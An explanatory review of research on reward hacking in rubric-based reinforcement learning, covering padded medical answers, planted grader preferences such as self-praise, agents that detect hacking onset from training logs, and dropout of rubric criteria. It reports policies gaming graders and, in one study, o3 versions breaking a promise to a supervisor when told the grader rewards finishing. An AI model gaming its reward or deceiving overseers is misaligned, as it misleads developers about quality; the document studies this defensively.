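At each saved version, the policy writes an answer y to a question x with the rubric C in its instructions. The program then computes how probable the policy finds each word of that same answer with and without the rubric. For an answer of T words, the gap is the average of

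(log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)) / T.

Suppose an answer has three words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 when the rubric is present and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 when it is absent. The ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average of their logarithms is −0.69, so a typical word is half as probable without the rubric. A value closer to zero means the policy already tends to write what the rubric would have led it to write.

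(Without the division by T, the average is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.)

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference graders' score at between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak-grader medical run, both peaked at step 250. They also peaked at the same step for the 14-billion-parameter policy, but for the 32-billion-parameter policy the gap peaked 75 steps before the score.

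The gap would be misleading if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the policy could then match them by getting worse too. The team checked the two weak-grader runs and found that the quality of those answers held steady. In medicine, the reference graders scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, while answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric. It could already meet most of the criteria when it saw them, so training must have largely taught it to guess what a rubric was likely to contain.

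Stopping at the gap's peak had only a small practical benefit. It lost at most 0.13 points of the reference score, apparently out of 100, while choosing the final version because the training grader scored it highest lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

The gap also can't detect problems outside the rubric, since it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric. In the strong-grader runs, the gap kept improving until near the end. A developer would have taken this as a reason to keep training, although graders without the rubric judged that the answers were getting worse.

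### When a higher rubric score means a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing the trained and untrained models from the strong-grader medical run on 500 questions. The three reference graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

After the team excluded ties, 432 questions remained, and the two methods agreed on only 27.8% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree by chance on about 26.6%. So knowing which answer won under the rubric barely helped predict which would win without it.

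The graders without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five aspects and on overall quality. The last column gives the changes for the same policy on HealthBench questions.

| Aspect | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
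| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. All three graders rated the trained model lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance, so the result does not come from one unusual grader.

The declines on HealthBench are smaller. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to its rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding faults. But the policy did not train on those rubrics, and these graders did not receive them. A simpler explanation is that answers to HealthBench questions grew to only 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times for the other questions.

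The overall rating fell in all four runs. As scored by GPT-5.4, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak training grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These figures suggest that the stronger grader removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science, and gaps in the rubrics could explain the rest. But each figure comes from one run, so part of the difference could be chance.

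### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding good material far more than they penalise adding bad material. A language model sorted all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions into *presence criteria*, which an answer meets by containing something, and *absence criteria*, which it meets by avoiding an error or fault.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model |
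|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
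| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

(The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group.)

The presence criteria raised the total score by 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points, while the absence criteria lowered it by 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost 0.086 × 51.6 = 4.4 points, about a third of what it gained from the presence criteria.

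Safety disclaimers improved the most, probably because a model can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer. The graders without a rubric did not consider the answers any safer.

The exact split depends on how the model classified the criteria. For example, it counted "uses clear, jargon-free language" as a presence criterion, although an answer meets it partly by leaving jargon out. Reclassifying every style criterion would still leave nearly 80% of the weight on presence criteria.

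The trained model met the criteria against false statements slightly more often, even though the same three graders rated it less accurate when they had no rubric. The graders may check accuracy less carefully when they have to apply about 26 criteria in one call. If so, part of the apparent rubric gap is another grader error, and the two problems overlap more than the experiment's design allows for.

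### More claims, and more false ones

The average answer in the strong-grader medical run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The team took answers to 200 questions at eight points in training, extracted their factual claims, and counted the false ones.

Pooling all the answers would hide any tendency for errors to increase as the rubric score rises, because hard questions lead to both low rubric scores and more errors. They therefore subtracted each question's own average over training, so that every answer was compared only with other answers to the same question.

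| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains two false ones on average and an answer with 50 contains five. A patient who follows all the advice in the longer answer therefore has more chances to come to harm.

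These correlations do not show that the presence criteria caused the growth. Length, claims and rubric scores all rose during training, and any quantities that rise together will be correlated. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the weights as a natural next experiment. They also ran each setup only once because they lacked computing power.

### Changing the weights

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran that next experiment in *Eat Your Precision*. They used the same policy, RubricHub's medical questions and the same instructions for grading without a rubric, but a different training grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model with the untrained one.

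| Reward | Wins against the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric score | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Training with the standard reward produced a more extreme version of the earlier result. On science questions, the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons, close to the 37.6% in the Scale AI experiment with the strong grader.

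In an extreme example of the padding, someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answers, signs off with "Stay well!" and then starts again under a new heading. It does this several times, recommending the same three antihistamines four times, until the answer breaks off mid-sentence. The model's answers average 9,195 characters, roughly what the 2,000-token limit allows, so they might have been even longer without the limit.

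Putting more weight on the absence criteria barely helped. Ryu and colleagues do not report how much weight they added, so a larger increase might have done more. But each criterion mostly forbids one particular fault, and a model can pad an answer in many ways that nobody thought to forbid.

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They cover all kinds of padding, but each is graded only as pass or fail. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group contain some padding, they all fail, and the criterion doesn't change their rewards relative to each other. This may be why the two criteria made so little difference.

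*Precision* here is the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and needed for the rubric. It rises slightly each time the policy drops a useless sentence, so unlike a yes-or-no criterion, it can give two padded answers different scores.

These results support part of the Scale AI team's explanation. The rubrics seem to lack a penalty for bad additions, but giving more weight to their existing absence criteria does not add one.

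### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a competing explanation, that the damage comes from adding up scores on separate criteria rather than from the content of the criteria. Adding them up let an answer with the wrong sodium bicarbonate dose outscore one with the right dose.

The study's main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics three times with different random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the two test scores, which the study calls coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness uses general HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

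| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Standard rubric score | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall grade for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Standard training lowered appropriateness with every seed, to between 24.3 and 28.4, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

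Tripling the value of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates did not help. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but also made almost no difference. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording worked better. A group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it, which recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third.

Grouping reduced the loss by a third without changing the criteria, so the shortage of absence criteria cannot explain all of the loss. Adding up the points separately does not fully explain it either, because two thirds of the loss remained after grouping.

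A test on the untrained model's answers shows how the two problems combine. Naming one more item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the standard reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Superficial additions raise the reward because they can satisfy the criteria, and they can make up for a serious omission because the points are added together.

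### The same padding with an exact reference

All these studies rely on language models as graders. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task where a program can compute an answer's true quality. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the program can determine exactly which ones decided the outcome.

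One training reward measured only recall, the share of the deciding features that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites eight features, including all three that matter, has a recall of 1, but its precision is 3/8 and its F1 score is 0.55.

The recall reward ended at 0.974, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4. A grader's preferences cannot explain the fall in the true score. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871.

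Rewards of this kind did harm in most repeated runs, but the amount of harm varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. Access rules are also far simpler than medicine. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding only what an answer includes leads to padding, but we cannot use it to estimate how much padding to expect in medical answers.

### What graders prefer when they have no rubric

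Graders are not neutral even without a rubric. In these comparisons, they had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance separately, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short answer that is fully accurate. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers.

Ryu and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with different instructions. The models in the table all trained on rewards that include precision, measured in different ways. For comparison, the untrained model's answers averaged 2,432 characters.

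| How the reward measured precision | Average length | Wins, original instructions | Wins, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| With criteria rewritten during training | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| By matching sentences to the rubric | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |

As the team claims, its method, shown in the last row, works under both sets of instructions. But the change in instructions also took the two models with the longest answers from losing most comparisons to winning most. The team did not use the new instructions to test the model trained on the standard rubric score. Its 3.1% result might have been much higher under them, and so might the trained model's results in the Scale AI experiment.

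The choice of grader matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two graders compare trained and untrained models without a rubric. The table shows how often each grader preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| General dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

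In medicine both graders prefer the untrained model, which agrees with the Scale AI result. In science they almost completely disagree. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does detect the padding in the science answers, because when asked specifically about repetition and unhelpful material, it failed nearly all of the trained model's answers that it had preferred. It judged the extra completeness worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. People could reasonably disagree too, since a student revising for an exam may want a fuller answer than someone with a quick question.

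In medicine, the rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85 points in the Scale AI experiment and by 1.13 in the replication with the standard reward. A loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, but language models gave these ratings, and neither team had clinicians compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

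## Planting a known preference in the grader to watch a model find it

Comparing graders is an indirect way to find false credit, since the reference graders can be wrong too. It is more direct to build a fault into the reward on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their setup, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), adds a preference they chose to an ordinary rubric grader's score, so they knew exactly which part of the reward was undeserved. The Scale AI team's exploitation rate could only estimate that part.

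### The planted bonus

Real graders have several preferences at once, for example for long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is good. When a score rises, it is hard to tell which of them the policy has found. CHERRL adds a single known preference:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b.

A grader applies the rubric to give the ordinary score, which runs from 0 to 1. A second grader sets b to 1 if the answer contains the planted feature and to 0 if it doesn't. Both graders are Qwen3.5-27B.

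The team planted one of four features in each run:

- certain words, such as "feel free" on medical questions and "empower" on instruction-following prompts
- blessing phrases, which in practice meant polite or reassuring closing lines
- self-praise, such as a final note that the answer meets every requirement (other teams have seen this in ordinary training and added criteria against it)
- a fixed format, in which the answer has three marked parts

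The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and, separately, on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with requirements that a grader can check. They did one run for each of the four features on each dataset, eight in total.

A made-up group of four answers shows how strongly the bonus can act. Only the worst answer contains the planted feature.

| Ordinary score | Reward with bonus | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
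|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | +1.34 | +0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.45 | −0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.34 | +1.52 |

The bonus turns the worst answer into the one that training reinforces most.

### When hacking counts as having started

Wang and colleagues define the onset of hacking with two measurements at each training step. One is the gap between the average reward and the average ordinary score. The two differ only by the 0.5 bonus for answers with the feature, so the gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earn it. If 20% of answers have the feature, the gap is 0.10.

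The other measurement is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, according to a pattern-matching program. An answer is high-scoring if its reward is at least 0.99.

The team smooths the gap and the share over five steps, then looks for the first step at which both reach set thresholds. It uses three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), so the 12 possible pairs give 12 candidate steps. It takes the most common candidate as the onset and the earliest and latest as the range.

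The second condition may add little. An answer without the feature needs an ordinary score of 0.99 to count as high-scoring, but an answer with it needs only 0.49. Most high-scoring answers can therefore have the feature while it is still uncommon overall. Members of the team read high-scoring answers without knowing which stage of training they came from. In four of the six runs in which the model hacked the grader, they found at least weak signs of the feature in 90% or more of the answers from before the onset.

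Neither condition requires the ordinary score to stall or fall, although the paper's general definition of reward hacking does. "Onset" here means roughly that a fifth of answers have the planted feature. A model that wrote "feel free to ask" often enough would reach onset even if its medical advice were improving.

### Six runs out of eight

Six of the eight runs reached an onset. The table gives the onset step, with the range in brackets, and each finished model's score on a test close to its training data. For VerInstruct, that test was IFBench, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions.

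| Training reward | Onset on HealthBench | HealthBench score | Onset on VerInstruct | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 42.8 | – | 31.7 |
| Ordinary score only | – | 47.4 | – | 33.3 |
| Words | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 | no hacking | – |
| Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| Format | no hacking | – | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |

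Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score by 4.6 points. Training with the word preference raised it by 1.6 points, and training with the blessing-phrase preference raised it by 0.4. Training with the self-praise preference lowered it by 6.7 points. On IFBench, all three hacked models scored lower than the untrained model.

These losses are large for such small habits, since a polite closing line does not make medical advice worse. Some of the drop probably comes from lost training signal. When only some answers in a group have the feature, the bonus outweighs differences in quality, so the model learns little about medicine from that group.

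That would explain a smaller gain but not a score below the untrained model's. Where the score fell that low, training may have reinforced poor answers that happened to contain the feature, as in the group of four above. On IFBench the feature itself could also lower the score, because a closing note of self-praise can break an instruction about length or how the answer should end. Both explanations are guesses. Each score also comes from a single training run, so a difference of about a point means little.

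The self-praise model trained on VerInstruct was the worst at following instructions but scored highest in its group on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares answers in pairs. It scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the model trained on the ordinary score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard grader may reward some of the habits that training had exaggerated.

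### Why self-praise took so much longer

The policy found the word preference on HealthBench by step 91 but didn't find the self-praise preference until step 460. Wang and colleagues call the ease of finding a preference its *discoverability*. They propose that it depends on whether the feature already tends to appear in good answers before hacking begins.

They measure this with an odds ratio, using answers from the first 60 steps and counting an answer as good if its ordinary score is above 0.5. Suppose there are 200 good answers, of which 20 contain self-praise, and 300 poor ones, of which 50 do. The odds of self-praise are 20/180 = 0.11 among the good answers and 50/250 = 0.20 among the poor ones, so the odds ratio is 0.11/0.20 = 0.56. A ratio above 1 would mean the feature is more common in good answers.

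| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier onset. The team's explanation is that ordinary training reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature that accompanies them spreads even before the bonus has much effect. The same training slows the spread of a feature that accompanies poor answers.

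With three runs per dataset, both datasets would show this order by chance one time in 36, so the pattern is only suggestive. None of the ratios is much above 1, and the features that the policy exploited early were roughly neutral. The clearest result is that the policy took longest to exploit the feature associated with poor answers.

The ratios also depend on the period measured. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio for format rises from 0.86 to 1.01 and the ratio for words on HealthBench falls from 0.91 to 0.78. Format then has the higher ratio but a much later onset. This does not refute the team's account, because the two runs used different datasets, but the ratios in the middle rows of the table are close enough that changing the period can change their order.

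The ordinary score also probably could not have held self-praise back for 460 steps. In the example above, 29% of the self-praising answers are good, compared with 42% of the others. That difference might lower the average ordinary score by about 0.1, much less than the bonus of 0.5.

Rarity seems a more likely cause. GRPO can only reinforce a feature that appears in at least one answer in a group, so it can't reinforce a very rare feature until one of the answers happens to contain it. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain the two runs that did not hack, since blessing phrases are unusual in replies to instruction-following prompts and rigid formats are unusual in medical answers. Self-praise may also have been rare at the start.

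Under both explanations, if a grader slightly favours answers that sound technical, a policy will probably exploit this early in training. This is an inference, because none of the planted features was medical vocabulary. Technical terms are common in medical answers, including good ones, so they are not associated with poor quality. The exploitation would also be hard to notice, because the use of terms and the real quality of the answers would rise together for a while.

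### How fast a discovered feature spreads

The team uses *exploitability* to mean how quickly the policy increases its use of a feature after finding it. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the format feature on VerInstruct.

Format is harder for Qwen3-4B to write. When simply asked to include each feature, the model succeeded in 100% of 300 trials for words, 98.7% for blessing phrases, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of producing a feature limits how fast it can spread, but only one slow run supports this.

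They also varied the size of the bonus. The table gives the step at which the prevalence of the feature reached each level.

| Bonus | Words on HealthBench: 20% | Words on HealthBench: 60% | Format on VerInstruct: 20% | Format on VerInstruct: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 168 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 111 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 100 | 169 | 312 |

A larger bonus made the word preference spread earlier but made no difference to format, which fits the idea that the model was limited by what it could write. The official onset for format did move, from step 316 with the smallest bonus to step 262 with the largest, but this may come from how onset was defined. A larger bonus produces the same gap with fewer answers, so if the gap thresholds stayed the same, the onset would come earlier even if the policy behaved identically.

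### Finding the onset from training logs

When a grader's flaw was not planted, the developer has no separate record of the undeserved part of the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a language-model agent could find when reward hacking began from the data a developer would normally have: the training step, the prompt, the rubric, the answer and its total score. Their agent, RHDA (Reward Hacking Detection Agent), can read samples from any step, run its own analysis programs and keep notes on its hypotheses.

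They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and with a fixed monitor that reads the policy's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps but does not receive the scores. In the table's last column, any onset inside the reference range counts as zero distance.

| Detector | Runs missed | Average error in steps | Average distance from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 20 | 2 |
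| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 33 | 13 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 45 | 14 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 0 | 46 | 37 |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| Fixed monitor of reasoning | 3 | 72 | 57 |

(The monitor's averages cover only the three runs in which it raised an alert.)

The best detector's error comes mostly from the format run, where it placed the onset 82 steps late but still inside the wide range. On the other five runs it was off by 4 to 16 steps. RHDA also beat Claude Code when both used Qwen3.5-plus, so its procedure, and not just the underlying model, seems to help.

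In the successful searches, agents compared early and late answers, guessed at a feature, measured how common it was at several steps, and then narrowed down where it rose. In one failed search, an agent using another model compared little more than the beginning and end of the log. It noticed the hacking but dated it to step 631, the last in the log, although the reference onset was step 116.

Detecting when a problem began did not always mean identifying it correctly. RHDA with the 397B model placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench within one step of the reference, but labelled the problem as a formatting template. A developer who used that label to repair the reward would have penalised formatting instead of self-praise.

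All six test runs involved hacking, so the agent's false alarm rate can't be estimated from these results. The two runs without hacking could have been used to test it. The agent also had the complete log, including everything after the onset, which a developer watching a run in progress would not have. Speed matters because the word preference on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, so an alarm that came 20 steps late would have missed most of the rise.

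### Planted and natural preferences

The planted bonus is much cleaner than a natural preference. It is worth half the range of the ordinary score, is all or nothing, and applies equally to every prompt. A real grader's preference for confident answers is probably weaker, depends on the question, and overlaps with its preference for long ones. Even the smallest bonus in the experiments, 0.3, would be an obvious fault in a real grader. The step numbers therefore do not predict how soon hacking would begin elsewhere, and the agent would probably find a subtler preference harder to detect.

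The benefit of this artificial simplicity is that the runs differ only in the planted feature. The planted preference is therefore the obvious cause when the self-praise model ends up 11.3 points below the model trained on the ordinary score, whereas the padding in the Scale AI experiment had several possible causes.

Wang and colleagues call the ordinary score "clean", but it also comes from a language model with preferences of its own. The policy could exploit those too, and the clean score would then rise without any real improvement in the text. This matters little for the onset dates, because errors in the ordinary score cancel out of the gap, but it matters much more for the evidence that quality stalled or fell.

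To check the clean score, two members of the team graded answers from 24 sampled steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average, which is small compared with a bonus of 0.5. However, an average difference does not show whether the grader became too generous as training went on. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using reference graders from three companies. *Countdown-Code*, another environment built to study reward hacking, avoids it by using mathematical problems, where the true reward is whether the solution is correct.

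### Learning to aim at the grader

The policy in CHERRL could find "feel free" by trial and error, without any notion of a grader. Training might also teach a model the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Two copies of each version were trained on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking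 via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader's described preferences had grown during training. A separate model that had learned to cheat on coding tests was also far more responsive to the coding style the grader was said to prefer than the same model without that training (a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33). The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short coding problems, so whether rubric training on medical or legal text has the same effect remains unknown.

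## Dropping, repairing and updating criteria

A developer who notices that a policy is exploiting its rubric can stop training, or change the reward and continue. One of the simplest changes is to ignore a random part of the rubric at every step, without rewording it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, borrowed this idea from neural networks, where switching off random units during training keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them.

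### A run that peaks at step 240

The team, most of whom work at Scale AI, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical questions and, in separate runs, on its science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, the policy answered test questions with different rubrics, from HealthBench Hard for medicine and from ResearchQA, a set of questions about scholarly research, for science. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these answers. Claude is the stronger grader but costs at least 20 times as much, too much to use for every reward.

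On HealthBench Hard, the scores from the two graders, Claude and GPT-4o-mini, rose together at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues measured similar curves for learned reward models. On ResearchQA, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in that run, every answer hit the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

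Yang and colleagues blame the gaming on the fixed rubric. Many rubrics contain stock criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy can earn those points across many prompts by opening every answer with a bulleted summary.

### How dropout changes the reward

At each training step, the procedure for one prompt is as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers.
2. A program picks a random share f of the criteria to leave out, always keeping at least three. This choice is called the mask.
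3. The grader checks each answer against the whole rubric in one call.
4. The reward is the weighted share of the kept criteria that the answer meets.

The program draws a new mask at every step, and tests always use the full rubric. Dropout needs no extra calls to the grader.

All 16 answers must share one mask because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose a rubric has six equal criteria and two identical answers each meet only the first three. If one answer's mask keeps the first three criteria and the other's keeps the last three, the rewards are 1 and 0, and training reinforces one answer and discourages the other. A shared mask gives identical answers the same reward. It also makes the total weight of the kept criteria the same for every answer, so that weight cancels when GRPO computes the advantages.

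Averaged over many masks, dropout does not favour any criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it multiplies every answer's average advantage by 1 − f, so its only other effect is to add noise. For one answer, the variance of that noise is

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict.

Suppose two answers are both ahead of their group by 1 point, and f is 50%. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, so the mask leaves it with a lead of either 1 or 0. The second leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria, so its lead stays near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the spread of a trick that satisfies one criterion more than it slows a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

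The same reasoning suggests that the formula cannot distinguish a broad improvement in quality from padding, because adding many loosely relevant facts to an answer can also satisfy a dozen criteria at once.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

Some rubrics ask for the same thing several times. One of the paper's examples has 16 criteria for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. Three of the criteria concern the fact that the injury becomes rare after about age five. One asks for the fact, another for the reason, and another for a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that states the fact again. (The same rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and wants each of two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice, so it contains keyword rewards of the crudest kind.)

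If a requirement has r copies and the program drops each one independently with probability f, it drops all of them with probability f^r. With three copies and f at 50%, the requirement is missing from one step in eight on average. If the program instead drops all the copies together, the probability is f, or one step in two.

Before training, *Block Dropout* turns each criterion into an embedding and groups criteria whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. It splits very large groups back into single criteria, because a chain of similar pairs can link requirements that have little in common.

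### What dropout adds to stopping early

The table gives Claude's scores. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the peaks are the best scores up to step 600.

| Test | Parameters | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
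| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 |

In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its peak beats training for longer with dropout, by 10 points for the largest model on science questions. The peaks are slightly inflated because each is the best of about 30 measurements, but luck can't explain a 10-point difference. If the developer stops both runs at their peaks, dropout gains at most 2.3 points with half the criteria dropped and 3.3 points with 30% dropped.

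Dropout therefore mainly reduces the loss from stopping too late. This helps a developer who cannot afford a strong grader to locate the peak and has no cheaper signal, such as the self-internalisation gap. But dropout doesn't prevent the decline: on science questions, the largest model still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

Yang and colleagues argue that dropout does more than delay the same decline. They compared runs at points where GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed the same share of criteria. When that share was 40% in medicine, Claude's score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without. When it was 35% in science, the score was 52.5 with dropout and 50.8 without.

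These gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The team repeated only one of the setups in the table, the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine with half the criteria dropped. The original run scored 26.2 and the repeat scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The largest medical gain in the paper, 3 points, comes from the original run and disappears in the repeat. The science results are stronger, with dropout ahead in all six comparisons by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

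Dropping half the criteria gave the smallest model no gain in medicine. For the largest model, dropping 60% lowered the medical score by 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to having too few criteria left to cover the important aspects of an answer. But a medical rubric has about 30 criteria on average, so about 12 would remain. The half-point difference may also be too small to mean anything.

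Block Dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six setups, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point lead comes from the later run of each method in the repeated setup. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout led by 1.1 points.

Dropout also leaves most of the false credit in place. At step 600 in medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 41.5% of all criteria, according to Claude, without dropout and 37.9% with half the criteria dropped. In science, the share fell from 43.4% to 34.7%. These figures measure grader errors. The experiment is weaker evidence about rubric gaps, because Claude also graded against a rubric and no people rated the answers. The team tested dropout only with a weak training grader, so it is unclear how much dropout would help with a stronger one, which Mahmoud and colleagues found much harder to exploit.

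### Criteria against known tricks

Dropout keeps every criterion as written, including the bad ones, but other repairs change the rubric itself. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes criteria with loopholes, which need rewriting, from missing criteria, which need adding.

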